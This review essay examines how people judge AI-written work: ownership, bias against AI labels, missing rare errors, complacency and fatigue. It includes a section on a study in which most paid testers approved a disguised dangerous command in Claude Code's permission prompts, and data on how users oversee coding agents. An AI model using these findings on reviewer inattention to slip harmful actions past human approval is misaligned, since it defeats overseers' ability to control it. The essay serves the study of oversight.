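### Whether AI-assisted work feels like one's own

If the endowment effect depends on a feeling of ownership, it should be weaker for text that an AI wrote. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), people who wrote without AI had an average ownership score of 6.19. Those who used AI and had to write prompts of at least 150, 175 or 200 words averaged 4.69, 4.70 and 4.54. People who wrote longer prompts had felt more ownership in the paper's first experiment, but here raising the minimum above 150 words made no further difference.

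*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) found that two kinds of AI writing assistance lowered felt ownership by 1.03 and 0.85 points, while personalising the assistance raised it by 0.43. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites a study in which people felt less ownership when the AI acted as writer than as editor. In another study it cites, people felt little ownership of the text when an AI wrote their entire postcard, but they did not name the AI as the author.

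None of these scores shows whether people misjudged the quality of the text. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people who wrote with AI said they had kept control, but they were almost always dissatisfied with the AI's drafts, and most asked for changes. This counts against the idea that people love whatever their prompt produces. The IKEA effect could still appear once the text is finished after several rounds of changes. According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), the separate effects of personalising an output and refining it step by step remain unclear, because existing systems often combine the two.

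### The scientific-writing trial

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), first released in November 2025, reports a randomised trial that recruited 300 people with a background in computer science, many of them students, to edit abstracts of published papers. The analysis covers 297 of them, because three gave malformed responses. Each person edited three abstracts. Depending on the group, these were either the originals or versions that GPT-4o had written from extracts of the papers, and the researchers told only some editors which kind they had. Editors could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted their work.

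The reviewers were 159 people, mostly graduate students. Three of them compared each edited abstract with the published one, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written the version the editor started from. The table shows how many single-character changes separated the edited version from the starting text, on average, and how often at least two reviewers accepted the result:

| Starting text | Editors told its source? | Characters changed | Accepted |
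|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

Editors changed human-written text significantly less when they knew its source. They also changed AI-written text less, but this drop was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.18), as could the rise in the AI text's acceptance rate (p = 0.08). The paper concludes that editors revised AI text more when they knew its source, but in its own figures they revised it less.

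Nobody in the trial edited their own draft, so it did not measure the effect of ownership, but it does show that people can be reluctant to change a text for other reasons. Editors changed the abstract less when they knew that a human had written it. They had no stake in the abstract, so Hazra and colleagues attribute their restraint to the social meaning of authorship. In an experiment that measured only how much authors changed their own drafts, such restraint could look like an endowment effect.

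The editors also rated how likely reviewers were to accept each abstract, before and after editing it, and were more confident afterward. This resembles the IKEA effect, but the editing may really have improved the text, and no reviewers judged the unedited versions. The confidence ratings are also unreliable, because editors who gave a higher rating got a larger bonus if reviewers accepted the abstract and lost nothing if they didn't.

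### Dislike of work labelled as AI-made

An expert who rejects an AI's revision may simply dislike AI writing. To measure that dislike, researchers show people the same texts under different labels. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, whom Hazra and colleagues cite, collected 16,200 judgments from crowdworkers. The workers chose between a human-written and an AI-written text with no source labels, correct labels or swapped labels. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used the same three conditions with 556 people, who compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. The table shows how often people chose the text that a human had really written:

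| Material | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased paragraphs | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33 points |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37 points |
| Persuasive texts | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32 points |
| Literary styles | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 14 points |

Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI's text in all four cases, but the labels reversed that preference. For the rephrased paragraphs this is clearly a bias, because the workers were judging readability, which doesn't depend on the source. The literary result may partly reflect respect for Queneau, whose name appeared on the human label. Haverals and Martin found a similar effect with neutral labels, but only when AI models were the judges. With the original labels, the models showed a bias of 34 points, so replacing human graders with automated ones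 may not help.

This dislike contrasts with the deference Greek teachers showed to harsh scores labelled as coming from an AI, but in that experiment the AI was presented as a grader, not an author. Dislike of AI writing could also hide an endowment effect. If ownership adds 6 points to an expert's score for a report they prompted, and knowing that an AI wrote it subtracts 6, the score will look unbiased.

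Evidence from people who judge writing professionally is less clear. Hazra and colleagues cite Fiedler and Döpke (2025), *Do humans identify AI-generated text better than machines?*, as another relabelling experiment, but its abstract describes a test of whether 63 German lecturers could recognise AI-written academic texts. They recognised 57% of them, and their quality ratings did not depend on who had really written a text. They could still have disliked texts that were labelled as AI-written, or texts they suspected were. *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024) tested how the real and assumed source of student essays affected quality ratings by 89 novice and 200 experienced teachers, and found mixed effects.

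## Declining sensitivity and scrutiny after many good results

An expert's verdict on AI work also depends on how good the earlier work was. After forty sound answers in a row, a reviewer may find the forty-first less impressive, or may miss a fault that would have stood out in the first. Four different changes can follow a run of good results:

| Change | What happens to the reviewer | Likely effect on verdicts |
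|---|---|---|
| Diminishing sensitivity | Each further gain impresses less | Too little credit for later improvements |
| Moving reference point | Expectations rise | Lower scores for work of the same quality |
| Complacency | Checks less | More missed errors |
| Criterion shift | Wants more evidence before calling something an error | More missed errors, fewer false alarms |

The first two changes make reviewers harder to please, while the other two make them more likely to let errors through, so average scores can stay level even as the reviewing gets worse.

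### Gains that impress less

In prospect theory, n equal gains from the same reference point have a combined value of n^0.88, if we use Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of the exponent. The tenth gain therefore adds

10^0.88 − 9^0.88 = 7.586 − 6.914 ≈ 0.67

or about two-thirds as much as the first. Most of the decline comes early. The second gain adds 0.84, and the hundredth still adds 0.51.

If an AI-written manual has ten equally serious faults and the AI fixes one in each of ten revisions, a reviewer who compares every revision with the original manual values the first fix at 1 and the tenth at 0.67. A reviewer who compares every revision with a faultless manual sees the remaining faults as losses. For that reviewer, the first fix reduces the loss by 0.67 and the tenth reduces it by 1, before the loss weight multiplies both. Whether late improvements disappoint therefore depends on what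 the reviewer compares them with, as well as on the exponent.

A weaker reaction to a late improvement can be correct, because a summary that was already clear gains little from becoming slightly clearer. But the last fix to a manual may be the most valuable one, because readers can now follow the instructions without checking them. To show a bias, researchers would need to present improvements of equal practical value in random order. They would also need a scale that leaves room for higher scores, since a reviewer who has already given 5 out of 5 can't rate a better output any higher.

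### Rising expectations

Suppose an expert expects answers worth 50 out of 100 and gets one worth 75. With the same exponent, this gain of 25 has a value of 17.0. After months of answers worth about 80, the expert expects 80, so another answer worth 75 is a loss of 5. With a loss weight of 2.25, this loss has a value of −9.3.

Diminishing sensitivity and a moving reference point predict different responses to a series of equal improvements. If the reference point stays fixed, each improvement counts for less than the one before. If it moves up to the latest version, each improvement counts as much as the first, but a good version that is no better than the last gets no credit. Researchers could test for a moving reference point by mixing an early output in with later ones and checking whether evaluators now score it lower.

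If the instructions define each grade, a lower score would be an error, because the answer still meets the same definition. If the instructions instead ask how the answer compares with the best available, experts should give it a lower score as other models improve.

### Why good judges miss rare errors

People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. One reason is that a sensible judge wants more evidence for an unlikely conclusion. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2, and missing a flaw is as bad as rejecting a sound item. When half of the items are flawed, the best criterion is 0, and the reviewer catches 84% of the flawed items and rejects 16% of the sound ones. When only 2% are flawed, the best criterion rises to 1.95, and the reviewer catches about 17% of the flawed items.

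Missing five flaws in six keeps the total number of mistakes low, even though it looks like negligence. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, a reviewer with a criterion of 0 would make about 159 mistakes, nearly all of them needless rejections. The same reviewer would make about 18 with a criterion of 1.95, nearly all missed flaws. Approving everything unread would produce 20 mistakes, so at this level of skill the review hardly reduces the number.

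The best criterion changes if misses cost more than needless rejections:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p × C_FA/C_M] / d′

Here p is the share of outputs that are flawed, C_M is the cost of missing a flaw and C_FA is the cost of rejecting a sound output. For the same 1,000 outputs, the results are as follows:

| Cost of a miss, compared with a needless rejection | Best criterion | Flaws caught, out of 20 | Sound outputs rejected, out of 980 |
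|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.95 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 10 times | 0.79 | 11.6 | 36 |
| 49 times | 0 | 16.8 | 155 |
| 100 times | −0.36 | 18.3 | 255 |

There are 49 sound outputs for every flawed one. If missing a flaw is 49 times as bad as raising a false alarm, that offsets the rarity of flaws, and the best criterion is the same as when half of the outputs are flawed and both errors are equally bad.

A high miss rate therefore doesn't prove a bias. The criterion is biased if it is stricter or looser than the true frequency of errors and the consequences of each mistake justify. This could happen if a lucky run of good outputs convinced a reviewer that errors were rarer than they are, or if a reviewer kept the same criterion when moving from harmless tasks to dangerous ones.

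### The low-prevalence effect in practice

The best summary of the evidence is about people searching for targets in images rather than judging AI output. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Participants included lay people and professionals, who searched for targets such as letters, weapons in luggage and signs of disease in scans. Each comparison was between a condition in which 1% to 30% of the images contained a target and one in which about half did.

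When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one. This criterion differed by 1.80 in Hedges' g (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity did not change reliably (0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). The criterion shifted more when the gap in prevalence was larger, and by about 0.97 more when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices.

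The direction of the effect is well established, but its size is less certain. Larger studies found smaller shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks explain this better, though both may have contributed. They found about 140 eligible comparisons but could get usable data for fewer than half. In some experiments they cite, the miss rate rose from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

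Experts also miss rare targets in their ordinary work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Half showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that cancer still appeared in only about 1% of the mammograms the 14 radiologists read. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session.

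| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers missed | Normal cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal screening work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Single session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in their normal work. All six readers found seven of these in the later session, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The radiologists were able to see most of the cancers they had missed.

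The settings differed in more than rarity. No real patient would suffer from a needless alarm in the single session, so the radiologists had less reason to hold back. Evans and colleagues answer that motivation should have been higher when the patients seemed real, but this doesn't rule out interruptions or time pressure in the clinic. The rates in the table imply a criterion of 0.16 in normal work and −0.28 in the session, which is the expected shift, but they also imply a lower d′ in normal work (1.37 compared with 1.79). Rarity doesn't usually reduce sensitivity, so something else may have caused part of the gap. Pooling the answers of 14 radiologists with different criteria would also make d′ look lower than it was.

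Evans and colleagues suggest that caution about rare events is usually sensible but may not be in cancer screening. Based on their figures, a reader with a d′ of 1.37 who minimised total mistakes at 1% prevalence would find fewer than one cancer in 100, but the radiologists found 70%. The radiologists' criterion would be the best one if a missed cancer were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. Whether they were biased depends on whether that ratio is right, which an experiment on attention can't settle.

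### When rarity makes people see more

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some of the students, who began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. This also happened when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when they offered them money to be consistent. When blue dots became more common, participants called fewer dots blue.

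The last of their seven studies is closer to expert evaluation, though it tested lay people. Participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals that ranged from clearly ethical to clearly unethical. Once unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Levari and colleagues argue that people judge most things against what they have recently seen. This works well for a shopper, who should count speckled bananas as ripe when there are few yellow ones, but badly for a radiologist, who shouldn't count more things as tumours because tumours have become rare.

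Feedback explains much of the conflict between this finding and the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment on simple visual judgments, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that rarity made people stricter about what counted as a target when they got feedback and looser when they did not. When feedback after each answer keeps showing that "no" was correct, people soon realise that targets are rare. Without feedback, people who keep answering "no" can't tell whether targets are rare or they are overlooking them.

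Experts respond to feedback in a similar way. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, to identify abnormal white blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. Each participant judged 360 images with feedback and 360 without. In each set, the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20% after the first 120 images. Both groups then became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal when they received feedback, although the professionals' criterion shifted less than the novices'. Neither group's criterion changed significantly without feedback. Among professionals who started without it, the criterion was 0.37 before the fall and 0.31 after.

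Those professionals were reluctant to call cells abnormal from the start, perhaps because they see few abnormal cells at work. Such prior knowledge can replace feedback. *Hip fracture or not?*, a study of diagnosis from images, reports that experts became stricter when fractures were rare, while novices became looser.

Reviewers of AI output seldom get feedback on each verdict. *When experience does not promote expertise* points out that identity checks wouldn't need a human screener if the right answer were already known. But reviewers often know a model's reputation or its published accuracy. The low-prevalence effect seems more likely when they expect few errors and the errors are easy to define, as with invented citations. They may instead widen the category of error if it is vague and they don't know how common such errors are.

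Suppose reviewers label chatbot answers as harmful or harmless, and the developer cuts the share of harmful answers from 10% to 2%. If the reviewers respond by labelling as harmful some borderline answers they used to accept, and these make up 3% of all answers, the measured rate falls only to 5%. The developer would then measure a 50% reduction, although the reduction by the original standard was 80%. No study described here tested this with experts labelling AI output.

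### Checking less

Complacency, meaning checking less because earlier work was good, can look like a criterion shift. Suppose a reviewer catches 84 of 100 flawed outputs and rejects 16 of 100 sound ones, which gives a d′ of 2. If the reviewer starts approving every second output unread, they will catch 42 flaws and reject 8 sound outputs. The standard formulas then give a d′ of 1.21 and a higher criterion. If the reviewer instead still read everything but raised the criterion until they caught only 42 flaws, they would reject just one sound output, and d′ would still be 2.

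People may also check every item but stop searching each one sooner. According to *How one block of trials influences the next*, people searching for rare targets tend to give up more quickly when they don't find one. Expecting few targets is enough to cause this. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalyses two studies by Reed and colleagues, each with 22 experienced radiologists who read 30 chest X-rays. Half of the X-rays were abnormal, whatever the radiologists had heard beforehand. They spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on each normal X-ray when they expected 9 abnormal ones, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 22.

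*Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, by Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues, reports that in earlier eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays, radiologists looked longer when they expected more disease, but their accuracy did not differ. The extra time may have achieved little, but the studies used so few images that they could easily have missed a small difference in accuracy.

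People can also check less carefully when a computer indicates that nothing is wrong. In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), 152 lay people searched mammograms for simulated cancers, which were present in 10% of the images. A computer aid was right about two-thirds of the time. People relied on it too much and missed more cancers when it failed. They missed the fewest when the aid showed a message only when it detected a cancer, and the wording was definite. An explicit message that no cancer is present may give people a reason to stop looking.

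### The test with 1,053 paid testers

The largest experiment on approving an AI agent's actions concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In manual review mode, the tool asks the user for permission before running a command that could change something. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured.

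Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

Rarity alone can't explain these results. The figure of 13.6% is close to the 17% that an ideal observer catches when 2% of items are flawed, but that observer had a d′ of only 2 and treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad. A clearly dangerous command should be much easier to recognise. With a d′ of 4, an observer who minimised total mistakes would catch 85% of such commands even if they made up only 2% of requests. The most natural explanation is that many testers didn't read the request, or read it without thinking about what it would do.

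Some may have read it and not cared. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command deleted something. But people who know that someone is evaluating them often take more care.

The decline from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret because Anthropic's design doesn't separate two possible explanations. The testers may have become habituated to the requests, paying less attention because the same box had appeared so often without consequence. They may also have been tired. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* makes a similar distinction for radiologists, whose performance could change during a session because of both time on the task and what they learn about the frequency of disease. Researchers could separate habituation from fatigue by giving two groups the same hours of work but different numbers of requests. They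 could also change the appearance of the request late in the session, which should restore attention if the testers are habituated but not if they are exhausted.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Testers who clicked through requests without reading them would have reached their fiftieth request sooner. If the timing of the dangerous command depended on elapsed time, more of these testers would be in the later group, and the catch rate would be lower there even if nobody's attention had declined. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the timing. It also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so we can't calculate their sensitivity or criterion.

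Even early in a session, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Repetition during the session may explain why the approval rate rose, but not why it was already high at the start. Some testers may have learned to ignore approval requests before the study.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its product, in which an automated check now approves most actions by default. The company had an interest in showing that human review works badly, and its own article on the study gives few details of the method. Anthropic conceded in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that people who carefully review every action might lose some safety by switching. The 13.6% describes how hired testers handled this kind of request and doesn't set an upper limit on how well a careful expert can do.

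### Whether less checking is efficient

One could reply that people are right to check reliable work less, because checking takes time. An expert should check an output if the expected saving exceeds the cost:

p × h × L > k

Here p is the chance that the output is faulty, h is the chance that a check would reveal the fault, L is the loss if the fault gets through and k is the effort of checking. Suppose reading a command takes ten seconds and reveals 80% of faults, and a fault takes ten minutes to repair. Reading then saves time on average only when more than about 2% of commands are faulty. So a programmer who stops reading such commands after hundreds of good ones is making good use of their time.

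Reading every command is worthwhile even when only one in 28,800 is faulty, if the fault would destroy a database that takes 100 hours to rebuild. Efficient reviewers would therefore keep checking where mistakes could do serious damage and check less elsewhere.

Some of Anthropic's usage data fit this description. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans it presents for a piece of work. A bad plan can waste hours, so it makes sense to read it closely. But people may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

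Experienced users also seem to supervise the tool in a different way instead of giving up on supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use from late 2025 to early 2026:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action is approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the tool | 5% | About 9% |

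People who let an AI tool run are also more ready to step in, so they don't seem simply complacent. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they first appear. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance, and newer users have less reason to interrupt a tool that keeps stopping to ask for permission. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, they found the tool slow, stuck or excessive. Others interrupted because they had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The figures also don't show how many serious errors users let through without interrupting.

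Other data from the same research fit the efficiency argument less well. Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Complex tasks offer more opportunities for mistakes, although approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. These percentages are upper limits, because an AI model classified the actions and sometimes misclassified actions without human involvement as having it.

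The dangerous commands are the hardest evidence to reconcile with efficient checking. Someone who saves effort on routine requests has to notice when one isn't routine, and in this study the only way to notice a dangerous command was to read it. A plan looks different from a routine request even before it is read, but a command that deletes a database appears in the same box as one that lists files. People may therefore divide their attention sensibly between types of request and still miss the rare dangerous one within a type. The programmers who almost always missed a silent defect after a correct task may have had the same difficulty, since the faulty code had passed the same automatic checks as sound code.

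Checking less also makes it harder to notice when a model has become less reliable. If its failure rate suddenly rises to 10%, a reviewer who checks every output and recognises every fault will find the first one after ten outputs on average. If the same reviewer checks only a random tenth of the outputs, it will take 100 on average, and the reviewer will have let through about nine other faulty outputs by then.

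In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. But its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%, and the physicians largely failed to notice the decline.

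The physicians' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, but in the last ten recordings they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The first group's unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate, so these physicians were giving up correct answers for wrong ones.

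The physicians did overrule many of the wrong suggestions, since someone who always followed the AI would have scored 0% at the end. The experiment doesn't show that the good start caused the later failures, because the AI's accuracy declined in the same way for every physician. The advertised accuracy of 96% may have influenced them more than nine correct suggestions did. Schlicker and colleagues could test whether the good start mattered by adding a second group whose AI is unreliable from the first recording. If early success makes physicians complacent, that group should overrule more of the wrong suggestions at the end.

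## Fatigue: what long sessions do to judgment

The testers who refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session may have been tired, or they may have stopped noticing a box they had already seen fifty times. Fatigue is one of several problems that can arise in a long session, and it takes more than one form.

### Vigilance, decisions and boredom

The vigilance decrement is a fall in how often people detect signals when they monitor something for a long time, as when a guard watches security screens all night. It resembles the low-prevalence effect, but it grows with time on watch even if targets don't become rarer. Decision fatigue is a drift towards the easiest option after many decisions. For a parole judge, that option is to leave the prisoner in prison, while for a reviewer of AI output it is usually to approve, because approving takes one click and rejecting requires a reason. Boredom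 is a loss of interest in a repetitive task, and a person can be bored after ten minutes without being tired.

| | Accuracy | Speed | Share of AI outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | More missed errors | Slower reactions to the errors people notice | Rises a little, because missed errors get through |
| Decision fatigue | More mistakes in favour of the easy option | Faster, because the easy option takes less work | Rises if approving is easier, falls if rejecting is easier |
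| Boredom | Lapses on good and bad work alike | Erratic, with rushes and long pauses | Little change, unless the reviewer keeps pressing the same key |

The size of a change in approvals can help separate lapses in attention from decision fatigue. If 2% of outputs are flawed, a reviewer who starts missing every flaw raises the approval rate by two percentage points at most. A rise of 20 points means the reviewer has also stopped rejecting sound or borderline work, which fits decision fatigue better. Boredom should lift as soon as the reviewer switches tasks, while a tired reviewer needs rest.

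A radiologist late in a shift could suffer from all three. To isolate the effect of fatigue, researchers could give the same radiologists two matched sets of scans, one before and one after a day's work, and swap the sets for half of them. Fatigue could then show up as a lower d′ in the evening, a shifted criterion, or both. Comparing errors at 9 a.m. with errors at 6 p.m. in ordinary work wouldn't be enough, because the mix of patients may change during the day.

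### The parole judges

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from court rulings rather than evaluations of AI output. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, by eight Israeli judges with an average of 22.5 years' experience. Each judge decided 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, in three sessions separated by a morning snack and lunch. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After a break, the rate returned to about 65%.

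Refusing seems to have been the easier option. A refusal took 5.2 minutes on average and a favourable ruling 7.4, and written refusals were about half as long as written favourable rulings. Nearly half of the rulings that Danziger and colleagues counted as refusals only postponed the decision. When they analysed the number of cases and the minutes since the break together, only the number of cases predicted refusals, so making decisions may have worn the judges down, rather than the passing of time. But the two measures were so closely correlated (0.72) that the analysis could hardly separate their effects, and nobody measured how tired or hungry the judges were.

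Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected that the order of cases was not random. They interviewed lawyers, prison and court staff, and a judge, and learned that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Within a session, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's own data, these prisoners made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer.

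Legal representation can't explain the whole decline. Even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and no late one did, the difference in their parole rates would produce a fall of 20 percentage points, a third of what Danziger and colleagues found. They also replied that the decline remained when they controlled for representation, but other differences between early and late cases could have contributed.

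### A judge who never tires

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a perfectly rational judge could produce a similar decline. The simulated judge has a rough time limit for each session and avoids starting a case that looks too long to finish. The argument runs as follows:

1. Favourable rulings take longer than refusals.
2. When little time remains, the judge is more likely to postpone a case that would end favourably.
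3. The cases that the judge does hear late in a session are therefore mostly refusals.
4. The postponed case opens the next session, so sessions begin with unusually many favourable rulings.

In Glöckner's example, 12% of favourable cases would fit into the time left when five minutes remain, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Suppose 1,000 cases are waiting and 360 deserve a favourable ruling. About 43 of those would fit, along with 294 of the other 640, so only 13% of the cases short enough to hear would end favourably, even though the judge has applied the same standard all day.

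Glöckner's simulation assumes that judges can guess a case's length in advance, perhaps from the thickness of the file, but Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew no details of upcoming cases. When Glöckner removed this assumption, the decline disappeared. It came back when Glöckner made neighbouring rulings slightly similar to each other and dropped the last 5% of each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph.

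The example probably also exaggerates the effect. Its percentages imply that the length of similar cases had a standard deviation of about two minutes, but the real figure was about five. If the same bell curve is widened to match, about 32% of favourable and 48% of unfavourable cases would fit, and 27% of the cases that fit would end favourably. This is only a rough check, because a curve that wide includes impossible negative times, and Glöckner got a similar decline with a more realistic, skewed distribution. Time management could explain a good part of the original pattern, but how much depends on unconfirmed assumptions about the judges.

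### Ego depletion and the size of the effect

Danziger and colleagues cautiously suggested that the judges were mentally depleted. This idea comes from ego depletion, the theory that self-control and deliberate choice draw on a limited mental resource that runs down with use. Large tests have given the theory little support. Glöckner cites a replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants, which found an effect of d = 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. A meta-analysis that corrected for publication bias put the effect between −0.10 and 0.25.

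By comparison, a fall in favourable rulings from 65% to 5% corresponds to a d of 1.96. The failed replications make it unlikely that depletion caused an effect of that size, but they don't rule out fatigue among judges, because a laboratory experiment may tire people much less than a morning of parole hearings.

A retest found a smaller decline. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) collected 804 more parole rulings made in the same setting in 2005, 2006 and 2008. The share granted fell from about 60% to around 30% within a session, equivalent to an effect size (d) of about 0.7. They also put the advantage of an early place in the session at up to 20 percentage points, which would make the effect smaller still. Two of the four researchers had worked on the 2011 study, so this was not an independent replication.

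Meier and colleagues addressed both objections. Officials said the prison service ordered cases at random at the time. Eleven other characteristics of the prisoners and cases did not vary with position in the order, and lawyers did not seem to explain the decline. The researchers also kept the rulings at the end of each session in their analysis, tested several of Glöckner's predictions, and found little sign that judges were mainly managing their time.

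Prisoners whose cases came up later were also more likely to return to prison, and Meier and colleagues conclude from this that early release reduces reoffending. But the same pattern would appear if the later prisoners were riskier in ways the files didn't record, in which case the judges would have been right to refuse more of them. Early and late prisoners had similar recorded characteristics, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The judges probably did become somewhat less favourable as a session went on, but the original figure is too large, and it is still unclear whether tiredness, hunger, mood or something else was responsible.

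### A null result in healthcare

If a long run of decisions generally damages judgment, the damage should also show up in other experts who make decisions all day. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) looked for it in the medical judgments of professionals at a national telephone service, who advise callers and assess how urgently they need care. They found no evidence of it.

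Andersson and colleagues also criticise the earlier literature. In most studies, researchers analysed existing sequences of decisions without preregistering the analysis, and they defined decision fatigue so loosely that many patterns could count as support. In the parole dispute, for example, researchers chose refusal as the "easy" option partly because refusals took less time.

These professionals were taking calls, not judging AI output, and the difference probably matters. Each call brings a new person who asks questions and expects an answer, which makes it hard to stop paying attention, whereas a reviewer can approve an AI's answer without reading it. The null result is therefore evidence against a general law that making decisions wears people out, but it is weaker evidence about rapid approvals that nobody checks.

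### Longer runs of the same label

Researchers who collect labels for AI systems have started to look for fatigue in their own records. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students, all native speakers of the southern African language Setswana, label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. People had written the tweets, so the study did not test how the students judged AI output. After training, the students labeled seven batches of about 500 tweets between March and May. Their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the steepest drop between the fourth and fifth.

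Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that the students had slipped into "autopilot", repeating the same label without much thought. The average length of a run of identical labels rose from 1.4–1.5 at the start to 1.7–1.9 near the end. The increase was clear for two of the three students, who also more often gave the same label five or more times in a row.

Longer runs can have an innocent cause, though. If labels come in random order, the average run length is approximately

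1 / (1 − Σp²)

where p is the share of each label and Σ adds up the squares. With equal shares of positive, negative and neutral tweets, the formula gives 1.5. The final dataset was about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives 1.62. A batch with 5%, 45% and 50% would give 1.83. A fully alert annotator would therefore produce longer runs if positive tweets became scarcer. To test for autopilot, researchers could shuffle each student's labels within a batch many times and see whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

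The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth full batch, but their speed did not correspond to how often they agreed. Most of the speedup came while agreement was still high, and the students spent about as long on tweets they agreed about as on tweets they didn't.

The time between the three students' labels for a tweet was the best predictor of their agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within one minute of each other, and 0.65 for the 2,148 whose labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that students who labelled a tweet together had the same energy and interpreted borderline cases the same way. They also note that the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, which spread the work over more days.

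A simpler possibility is that the students sometimes sat together and talked. The project design had them work independently and hid their labels from one another, but all three reached the same tweet within the same minute 901 times, which would rarely happen if they were working separately. If they compared notes early on and worked alone later, agreement would fall even if nobody got tired, and the early labels would look better than they were.

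### A steady pace

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories, and the researchers logged the time each reader spent on every pair. Readers' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair, but each reader kept a fairly steady pace from the first pair to the last.

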